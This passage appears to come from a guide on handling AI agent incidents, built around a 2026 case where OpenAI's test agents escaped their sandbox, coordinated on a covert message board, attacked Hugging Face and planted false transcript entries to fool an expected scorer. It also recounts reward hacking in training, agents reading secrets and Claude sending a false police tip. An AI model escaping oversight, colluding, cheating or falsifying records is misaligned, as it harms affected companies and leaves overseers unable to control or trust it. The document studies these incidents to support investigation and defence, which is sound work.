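Larkfield asks the provider only to keep the records, which is hard to refuse. The window starts six months back because the agent that set off the alarm may not have been the first to gain access. For example, OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face accounts in May, two months before the main intrusion. The request to copy machines before rebuilding them is also practical, because OpenAI preserved the storage of a compromised internal service when it took the service offline on July 5.

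The letter also has some legal value. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a dated letter makes it harder for the company to say it didn't expect one. The letter does not give Larkfield a right to see that evidence. Larkfield should also keep its own logs and follow Ticong's advice to document staff time and outside help from the start, and to record service disruption separately.

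The next day Larkfield sends its list:

| No. | Record | Time window | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every Larkfield system, account and file the agent reached or tried to reach | May 12 to now | Spreadsheet, times in UTC | To close the way in and compare with Larkfield's logs |
| 2 | Every Larkfield credential in the agent's records | May 12 to now | Encrypted list saying where the agent found each one | To replace them and remove the source |
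| 3 | Locations of all copied data, and who could open it | November 10 to now | List with file names, sizes and access records | To decide whether to warn customers |
| 4 | The trace of each run that touched Larkfield | Whole run | Original file with a time for every action, plus a readable index | To reconstruct what happened |
| 5 | The agent's instructions and permissions | Start of run, with later changes | Exact text | To tell a person's mistake from the model's |
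| 6 | Reasoning text about Larkfield | First mention to last action | Original text, not a summary | To learn what the agent wanted and whether it knew the target was real |
| 7 | Messages and shared memory that mention Larkfield | May 12 to now | Original text with sender and recipient labels | To find other agents that hold its data |
| 8 | Monitoring alerts and staff responses | Start of run to November 12 | Alert log with staff names replaced by roles | To establish when the provider could have acted |
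| 9 | Model version, settings and later changes | November 10 to now | Signed statement | To ensure that later tests examine the same model |
| 10 | Missing, deleted or redacted records, and the searches used to find the rest | May 12 to now | Signed statement | To judge how complete the answer is |

Items 1 to 3 are urgent, and Larkfield should ask to receive them within a day. It could reasonably allow two weeks for the others. The readable index in item 4 matters because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a raw log may record only that an agent clicked on part of a screen, when a reader needs to know that it clicked "approve".

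If a customer's agent had caused the incident, Larkfield would send the same letter to that customer, who might hold most of items 4 and 5. Even then, the record might be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context users supply.

Larkfield should not request everything. Wijk and colleagues read transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and used about $400,000 worth of AI access to analyse them in six days. A small company could not read a similar volume of records.

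### When the provider refuses

Privacy is a strong objection to disclosure when the agent belonged to the provider's customer, because the trace may include that customer's documents and personal data about other people. The provider can reduce this risk by handing over only the parts that concern the injured company and replacing names with consistent labels. Some risk remains, because *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised data.

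Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold logs when the incident happened during a provider's own test. Test tasks are mostly artificial, and much of the private data in the logs may belong to the injured company or its users. A provider can hardly cite privacy to withhold Hugging Face's own passwords from Hugging Face, for example.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Reasoning text can reveal how a provider trains its models, and a competitor with enough of it could use it to train its own model. Hugging Face doesn't sell a rival to ChatGPT, but the next injured company might be a competitor. Such a company could read the records on the provider's premises without taking copies, or the two sides could appoint a neutral examiner to answer agreed questions, such as whether any agent opened a particular table. The examiner needs access to the original records, because one who works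 from the provider's summary adds little.

Better recording systems could eventually make logs and transcripts easier to obtain. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design that would let investigators reconstruct events across several firms without seeing the firms' proprietary internals. The design would also capture the records where the agents cannot reach them.

A trace may contain working instructions for a break-in, which is a good reason to delay publishing it. The provider should still share the instructions with the company whose systems are vulnerable, because it needs them to make repairs. The provider can send them to named staff over a secure channel, then release a redacted trace more widely once the company has fixed the flaws. If other companies use the same vulnerable software, its developer should also get the relevant part early.

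Litigation risk is probably providers' strongest objection to sharing records, and the one they mention least. A trace might show that an alert went unread for days, and redacting that alert would defeat the purpose of the request. The two sides can agree that handing over records is not an admission of liability, and the company requesting them can promise to keep them confidential. But it should not promise never to use them in a claim, or agree to terms that stop it from warning its customers, its insurer or a regulator.

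A provider's lawyers may also direct the investigation. OpenAI's report lists CrowdStrike among the outside experts whose role was to assist counsel. In the United States, such experts' reports may be privileged, so the provider can lawfully withhold them, but existing logs don't become privileged just because a lawyer has read them. An injured company should therefore ask for the logs before the reports. If the provider still refuses to hand over the logs, a court may eventually order it to, but that takes much longer than a security team can wait.

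### Sharing the records privately or publishing them

Delangue asked OpenAI to release redacted traces to all researchers. Most affected companies would ask for less, and some would object to publication, because the traces of a successful break-in also show the victim's weaknesses.

Releasing logs privately to the affected company is faster than publishing them and can be more complete. The provider doesn't have to remove the company's passwords, file names or network details, which are what the company needs first. But nobody else can check the provider's explanation or recognise signs of the same agent in their own logs.

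*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022 and found that general incident repositories rarely capture the mechanisms involved. Publishing agents' logs and transcripts would help fill this gap by letting researchers compare how agents went wrong. It might also settle the disagreement over what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, since more people could examine the evidence.

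Once a trace is published, the provider can't retrieve every copy, so any private user data that the redaction missed stays exposed. The sensible order is for the provider to give the injured company its records at once, let the company fix its systems and check the proposed redactions, and then publish. Delangue's request is compatible with that order. A plan to publish later is not a good reason to withhold the records from the company now.

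### Gaps and false entries

Even a cooperative provider may hand over an incomplete record. Wijk and colleagues first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss anything the investigators don't yet know about. A later, broader search for any agent that had used the main message board produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. This is why Larkfield asks which searches the provider used.

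Most of the transcripts were still missing small pieces, and some had been cut short. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to reconstruct the course of the attack, but a company trying to match one suspicious login would want more precise times.

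Wijk and colleagues found small-scale false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These entries were obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated an intent to mislead an automated scorer rather than human investigators. But the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

By contrast, OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. An injured company should therefore ask which record it is getting.

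The company should also compare the provider's transcript with its own logs. Even if the transcript contains a false entry, the server's logs should still show what reached the server, unless the agent altered them too. If the transcript shows a harmless command at 15:10 and the server logged a database export at the same moment, the company can ask the provider about a discrepancy that neither record would reveal alone.

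Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A company that uses AI for this work should have a person check every passage it intends to rely on.

### How long the records last

Routine deletion can destroy the evidence before anyone asks for it. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing by default. Retention terms change and can differ between products, so a customer should check the current terms for the service it uses.

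Some incidents take longer than 30 days to discover. Anthropic took at least 88 days to notify anyone of the earliest of its three test incidents. It could still investigate because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. Under a 30-day retention limit, those transcripts would already have been deleted.

The EU's AI Act will require firms to keep automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, once the postponed duties begin in December 2027 or later. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may still be too short for an attack that builds up slowly, and that the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. A customer can ask for more in its contract:

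> **Preservation of agent records.** The Provider shall keep the trace of every agent run under this agreement, including the original reasoning text, for at least 180 days. If the Customer has chosen zero data retention, the Provider shall instead give the Customer the means to store the full trace itself. Within 24 hours of written notice of a suspected agent security incident, the Provider shall suspend deletion of all related records. It shall keep them for two years or until any related claim ends, whichever is later. Before wiping or rebuilding an affected system, the Provider shall copy the records on it, unless the delay would allow the incident to continue. It shall store the copies where no agent can alter them. Within ten days of the notice, the Provider shall give the Customer the records that concern the Customer's systems. It may remove other customers' identities and its own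 trade secrets, but shall mark and explain each removal. An independent examiner may inspect what the Provider has removed.

Providers will object most to paragraph 1, because long storage costs money and leaves more private data to steal. A customer could accept 30 days if it keeps its own copies of everything it can see, in storage its agents have no credentials for. It should insist on paragraph 2, which costs the provider almost nothing until there is an incident. An affected third party has no contract to put the clause in, so it should send its preservation letter the day it learns which provider was involved.

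## Root-cause reports and outside investigations

A company with full logs can reconstruct what an agent did on its systems, but the logs don't show why the provider's staff let a test continue after an alert, or what the model's training had rewarded. At first only the provider can answer such questions, so most root-cause reports come from the company whose model did the damage. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI wrote its own report and let three outsiders examine part of the evidence for a separate one. Both reports came out on August 26, 2026.

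### What a root-cause report must answer

An injured company can check a provider's report against five questions:

1. What set the incident off? The provider should identify the model version, the task, the agent's first unauthorised act and the time of each important step.
2. Why did each safeguard fail? For every control that should have stopped the agent, the provider should state whether it was missing, switched off, badly set up or defeated.
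3. Which warnings did the provider miss? Each one needs a date, the role of the person who saw it, what that person knew and what they decided.
4. Why did the model act as it did? The provider should give evidence from the model's reasoning, its training and repeat tests, and discuss the explanations it rejected.
5. What will change? Every repair should answer a failure listed above, and should have an owner, a deadline and a test.

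Providers are tempted to stop investigating once they find one true cause. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in JFrog's package-storage program, but OpenAI's own decisions also contributed. OpenAI had connected the program to the outside world, many agents shared one credential for it, and staff who had already seen agents misuse it let the tests continue. A report that covered only the flaws would leave out these decisions and suggest that JFrog's patch had solved the problem.

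### What OpenAI explained well

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report 36 days after admitting its role. (CrowdStrike took 18 days to explain its 2024 outage, which had a much simpler cause.)

The best part of OpenAI's report is its account of events, which gives a timeline from April 20 to July 20, timed to the minute, and traces the trouble back to ordinary training rather than the hacking tests. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not download. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried to get online through the package program, but failed. Other agents had succeeded by May 26.

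OpenAI also identifies several safeguards that failed. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use shared services that did. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it paid less attention to research runs than to its staff's use of models for coding.

After discovering on July 5 that agents had taken control of the package program, OpenAI staff rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, about three hours after the earliest run in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied. OpenAI gives less detail about this first repair and does not explain who approved the restart or what tests the rebuilt program had passed.

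### The decision of June 27

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package program to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents had gained administrator rights over the program the day before, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders knew.

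A fairly innocent explanation accounts for only part of what the responders had seen. ExploitGym tests hacking, so an agent that scans a network can look like it is doing its job, but no ExploitGym task called for agents to leave one another messages.

OpenAI does not explain the reasons for the advice, and the right remedy depends on those reasons. If the on-call staff lacked the authority to stop a research run, OpenAI needed a new rule. If they had the authority but thought the behaviour was normal, they needed better training. If they were worried about delaying a model, the problem lay with management.

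Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, which came from runs that started on July 7 or later, but it would probably have made somebody senior look at the message board. OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet one team had seen agents using a board in May, and responders had identified one on June 27. OpenAI gives one sentence to this failure to pass information to the people who needed it, though it may be the most important finding in the report.

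OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", adding that this is clear "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is too generous, because staff saw these signals at the time. Axios reported them as warnings that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on".

### OpenAI's explanation of the models' behaviour

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that seldom gave up, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

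OpenAI then examines training. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for good results, which makes whatever behaviour produced them more likely. One agent, assigned to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to copy the original and earned a reward for it. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs behind the incident. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board. OpenAI believes that training its models to work together through an approved tool led them to improvise their own channels.

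This evidence comes from a review of millions of runs, and OpenAI was more candid in sharing it than a company expecting lawsuits had to be. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario". If training had been strengthening these habits, the next incident may require less bad luck than this one did. A company deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents access its systems should give the training evidence more weight than the "outlier" description.

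### What OpenAI left out

The report covers technical lessons. When it came out, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff respond to misbehaving models in training and testing, and it gave no completion date. An explanation of June 27 would belong in that review, so the report only partly answers the third question on the checklist. An injured company should ask specifically for the review, because a provider that has published a long report may think it has published enough.

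*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report also omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's account of the intrusion is a few pages shorter than OpenAI's but contains code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's is almost all prose, with the timeline at the end.

Leaving out code is prudent if it would help an attacker, but it is less clear why OpenAI withheld the instructions, which Delangue had asked for. Wijk and colleagues supplied some of the missing detail, reporting that each agent was clearly told to use only one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. That counts against the theory that the prompt was simply careless.

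On the last question, OpenAI's promised repairs fill seven pages, mostly without deadlines.

### How the outside investigation worked

The unpaid outside team, which had free use of OpenAI's models, consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. Wijk and colleagues describe the investigation in enough detail for another company to copy it:

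1. On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym's design had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. It also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13.
2. On the first visit, which ended on July 31, the team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the main message board. It also interviewed about eight researchers.
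3. The first draft, on August 1, drew no confident conclusions, because the team could not tell how much evidence it was missing.
4. On the second visit, on August 5 and 6, the team picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most were absent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.
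5. On the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that the team could check. Of 100 random messages, the team traced 99 to an agent in its collection.
6. OpenAI then commented on the final draft and redacted parts of it. The team published on the same day as OpenAI, without having seen OpenAI's report.

The random test in steps 4 and 5 is the part most worth copying. An injured company can run a small version by choosing 20 events at random from its own server logs and asking the provider to point to each one in the transcripts. If six are missing, the company knows that the transcripts are far from complete.

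OpenAI restricted what the investigators could examine and publish. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest and did most of the investigators' analysis. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they had to paraphrase others. They did win the right to describe the terms of their work and to tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions.

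### What the outsiders found

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents that had already been active on the board joined in quickly. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. OpenAI's report describes a "collective" without conveying this scale, which matters to a company planning its defences because blocking one account or agent would have achieved very little.

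The outside investigators also explained why the agents kept going after working out, within hours of finding one another, how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's set-up had no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

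The two reports disagree about the agents' motive, which the investigators tried to measure. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Most had both motives, so the reports mainly disagree about which came first. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

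Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but in all the transcripts the team found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person. None of them did, and some noted that they had no way to. Providers could give every test agent a simple channel for reporting trouble to staff. This wouldn't have stopped the hundreds of agents that willingly took part, but one report on July 8 would have been enough to start an inquiry.

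The agreed scope excluded safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, and how training had produced the behaviour. The outside investigators therefore examined the checklist's fourth question in depth and added a great deal on the first, but could not address the other three.

### The dispute over independence

Wijk and colleagues write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Critics replied online that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated chooses the dates, approves the questions, can delete passages and decides whether to invite anyone next time. Investigators who embarrass one provider may get no invitations from others.

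The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from allowing outside investigations, and they disclose that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

The critics' objection to the dates is strong. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. That happened on July 19, six days after the agreed period ended. OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators on July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board by then, but they could not rule this out and had no transcripts from the day when tampering would have been easiest.

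The findings deserve trust on the questions they cover. OpenAI invited the team back twice when the team complained of gaps, and the resulting 91-page document contains a lot that is unflattering to the company. But the critics are right about the arrangement itself, because OpenAI could have refused to cooperate at any point, and the subjects it kept out of scope include those most likely to embarrass its managers.

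Two later reviews involving Anthropic, neither of them an incident inquiry, show how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers expect different terms in future. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company that reads "independently reviewed" in a provider's report should ask to see the terms of the review before relying on it.

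Several changes would answer the critics:

- Providers and investigators should settle the terms before any incident, when the provider does not yet know what it will want to hide.
- Investigators should choose the dates and be free to follow the evidence into management decisions.
- Providers should redact only on listed grounds, such as live security flaws and personal data, and a neutral person should settle disputes.
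- Investigators should be able to run the model involved in a sealed environment.
- A common fund should pay for the work, including the use of another company's models for the analysis.

Running the model matters because a transcript can suggest the wrong motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool after that tool began to malfunction. The behaviour looked like deliberate deception but disappeared once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by writing the practice answers into its work. It stopped when it had to note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggests poor judgement more than a plan to cheat. With access to the research model, Wijk and colleagues could have tried similar changes, such as telling the agents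 plainly that no scorer would read their transcripts.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called in July for AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with outsiders in charge. The investigations would focus on what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. OpenAI's terms allowed its outside investigators to examine only the motives.

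### The Microsoft email inquiry

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed the breach first, partly because it paid for detailed logs that Microsoft did not include in its cheaper licences.

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, in 2022 to study major cyber incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, as OpenAI did. But the Board controlled its own conclusions and was free to judge management.

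The Board also kept asking questions after Microsoft had published an explanation. In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a file saved during a system crash. In November it acknowledged to the Board that this was inaccurate, since it had found no such file containing the key. Microsoft corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Without the Board, customers might still believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause.

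The investigators at OpenAI had no comparable role after August 26. Nobody outside the company has a standing right to ask whether it has finished its review of June 27 or still believes everything in its report. An injured company can at least ask the provider to promise corrections in writing within a few days of learning that a stated cause was wrong.

Microsoft also agreed in July 2023, under pressure from the US government and well before the Board reported, to give customers more detailed logs at no extra charge. It doubled the standard retention period to 180 days. Microsoft had previously sold this security evidence as a premium product, which looked bad after the incident. The change is a good precedent for anyone asking an AI provider for fuller traces.

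In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in the middle of their inquiry into Chinese intrusions at American telephone companies. The department had named no replacements by the end of that year, and the Board has played no visible part in the Hugging Face case.

### Air-accident investigation

The critics take as their model the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. It can take control of wreckage and flight recorders, question witnesses and issue subpoenas. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to help because they know the aircraft best, but it bars their lawyers and insurers from taking part and determines the cause itself.

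In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Boeing gave reporters details during the investigation without permission, and the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information. OpenAI, by contrast, decided what the team investigating it in 2026 could see and publish. The NTSB eventually found that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The 2026 team had no permission to reach that kind of conclusion about management.

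| | METR and Redwood Research, 2026 | Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft case | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | OpenAI, by agreement with the investigators | The government and the Board | The NTSB |
| Power to compel evidence | None | None | Subpoenas |
| Control of the published text | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The Board | The NTSB |
| Access to what failed | Transcripts, but not the main model | Interviews and documents | Wreckage, recorders and tests |
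| Management decisions | Out of scope | A central finding | In scope |

American law also addresses the fear of lawsuits. Nobody may use the NTSB's report on the cause of an accident as evidence in a claim for damages, so companies can discuss causes more freely. Claimants can still use the investigators' factual records. A similar rule for AI incidents would remove one of the stronger excuses for keeping outsiders away from questions like the one about June 27.

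The comparison with aviation has limits. Airliners seldom crash, whereas AI companies were reviewing tens of thousands of possible agent incidents in September 2026, so an agency could investigate only a few. Air investigations also often take a year or more, and a provider may replace its model twice in that time. The NTSB partly solves this by publishing preliminary facts after about 30 days and issuing urgent recommendations whenever it finds a danger. An agency for AI incidents could do the same, but someone would first have to tell the provider to keep the model.

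## Stopping the agent, restricting access and checking the repairs

An investigation can take months, but a company with an agent in its systems needs it stopped immediately. The provider can shut down its own tests or models, the platform that the agent has entered can block it, and a customer can switch off the agents it runs on the provider's model. Platforms and customers can often act faster than the provider and don't need its consent, but the providers' restrictions received most of the publicity in 2026.

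### What OpenAI shut down

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alarm at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read the 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems, took full control of a machine in its cloud and created a new administrator account. Stopping the runs within half an hour would probably have prevented all of this.

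OpenAI was thorough once it began restricting access. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut most of the research environment's outside connections and removed the package-storage program that the agents had used to get out. Its staff also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

By July 23 OpenAI had reported that all work on the research model's family had stopped, and it had locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 28 OpenAI said publicly that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. But its technical report shows that on July 29 it shut down another saved version from the same family that its first search had missed. The public statement may have been true of the model it described, but a company told that a model has been shut down should still ask how the provider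 looked for other copies.

OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and says the incident did not affect the availability of its products. It relied on the product's safeguards, which were not in place during the test.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also slowed the development of new models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The Hugging Face intrusion was one reason. Another was OpenAI's conclusion on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have hacking abilities that the company's rules class as critical.

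The second pause followed a smaller incident. On September 20 an agent assigned to look up information got around the network restrictions in its training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company announced on September 25 that it had paused training, testing and tool use for its newest models, and said it would not restart the affected run. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers continued as normal.

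Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again. It resumed training four weeks later, on October 23, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

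### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review found that some of them might have had internet access. It later paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and that it had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This rule is better than a fixed number of weeks because it ties the return to finished work. An injured company could reasonably ask to see the criteria.

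Anthropic imposed the broadest restriction in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the false tip to the Philadelphia police and other cases in which Claude got around restrictions, such as by reaching data that a website charged for. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but narrower bans had already proved inadequate, since the false tip came from a test in which the model was supposed to browse.

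### Which steps outsiders had asked for

In July, the people quoted by Fortune (2026) mostly wanted details from OpenAI, and Delangue wanted traces and computing power. The companies chose most of the restrictions themselves.

| Step | Date | Had outsiders asked for it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ended ExploitGym | July 19–20 | No, it acted before announcing its role |
| OpenAI locked away the research model | July 23–29 | Not among the main public demands |
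| Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests | July 23 | No, it acted on its own review |
| Both companies paused some training | July and August | In part: more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build a way to slow development |
| OpenAI paused training again | September 25 to October 23 | In part: lawmakers and technical experts wanted slower development |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in its evaluations | October 9 | Not specifically |

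Each company decided for itself when to pause over the summer and when it was ready to start again. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which both companies endorsed and which may have helped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

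An advocacy group has asked a court for an order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking. Without such an order, an injured company can't make a provider pause anything. The company's best request is narrow, such as keeping a particular model off the internet until the provider has shown the company a successful test of the repair. A provider can grant that without giving up an expensive training run.

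These pauses came too late to help Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out on July 13, but they could protect other companies the agents might have entered next.

### Blocking the agent at the platform

A platform can act quickly when it controls an outside product's connection to its data, as Salesforce did in August 2025. Salesforce stores customer records for other businesses. Thieves had stolen the access tokens of Drift, an AI chat product made by Salesloft, and used them from August 8 to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. On August 28 Salesforce also disabled its connections to Salesloft's other products. It restored those connections on September 7, after the security firm Mandiant had checked that Salesloft's systems were separate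 from Drift's, but left Drift disabled.

People were using Drift's tokens, so this was not a case of an agent acting on its own. It is still a useful precedent because Salesforce cut access without first settling who was at fault, and restored each product only when there was evidence for doing so. Those harmed by the shutdown included customers who had done nothing wrong and lost a tool they used every day.

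Hugging Face could not have done the same to OpenAI, because the agents used other people's credentials and relayed their traffic through outside services. Suspending OpenAI's account would have had almost no effect. A platform can cut off an agent in one step only if the agent uses its own registered connection. Platforms can encourage this by giving registered agents stable access with narrow permissions and by blocking disguised automated traffic.

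Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether a platform can exclude an agent that a user has chosen to use. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity released an update within a day to get around a technical block. Perplexity replied that an assistant acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer.

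In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Perplexity from using Comet in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed in showing that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court soon put her order on hold, so a platform that wants to cite the ruling should first check the status of the appeal.

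Amazon also has a commercial motive, because a shopping agent doesn't look at advertisements and may one day send buyers elsewhere. If platforms can exclude any agent they dislike, some will call their competitors a security risk. Long bans should therefore require evidence, but a platform shouldn't have to wait for it while an agent is copying data. A fair approach would let the platform block the agent at once and require it, within a few days, to give the agent's operator the reason, the relevant logs and the conditions for regaining access.

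### Suspending the provider as a customer

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, published an open letter to the bank's software suppliers. He complained that they were putting new features ahead of security, and that modern online services often connect directly to a customer's most sensitive data. The bank had already isolated certain suppliers after they were compromised. Opet wanted suppliers to show continuously that their controls worked, instead of relying on yearly compliance checks.

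JPMorgan has one of the largest technology budgets of any bank, so it is unusually well placed to make such demands. The letter is still worth copying, because a supplier that has changed its practices for a bank may offer smaller customers the same terms. The letter also treats isolation as an ordinary response to an incident, which makes isolation easier for a smaller company to propose.

Leaving a provider for good is much harder. The customer has to rewrite its agent's instructions, test the new model on its own work, repeat its privacy and security reviews, and perhaps pay for two services during the change. Most agents support only one provider's models, so the customer usually needs a new agent too. The new provider may be no safer, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all confirmed incidents within a few weeks of one another. Nolan also observes that providers fear losing customers to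 a more capable rival if they slow down too much. A threat to leave could therefore make a provider rush, unless the customer says clearly that security is the reason.

Most customers should therefore plan for a partial suspension. They can cancel the agent's keys to live systems but let it keep reading copies of data or drafting work for a person to approve. PocketOS could have prevented the deletion it suffered by giving its agent a key without permission to delete. A customer can cancel a key in minutes, and should practise doing so before it has to. For the most important jobs, it can also keep a second provider's model tested and ready, or a written procedure for doing the work by hand.

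### More access for defenders

Some people wanted models restricted, but Hugging Face wanted them used more, because commercial models' filters had blocked its own investigation. It used an open-weight model instead, which also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data on its own machines. Hugging Face added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

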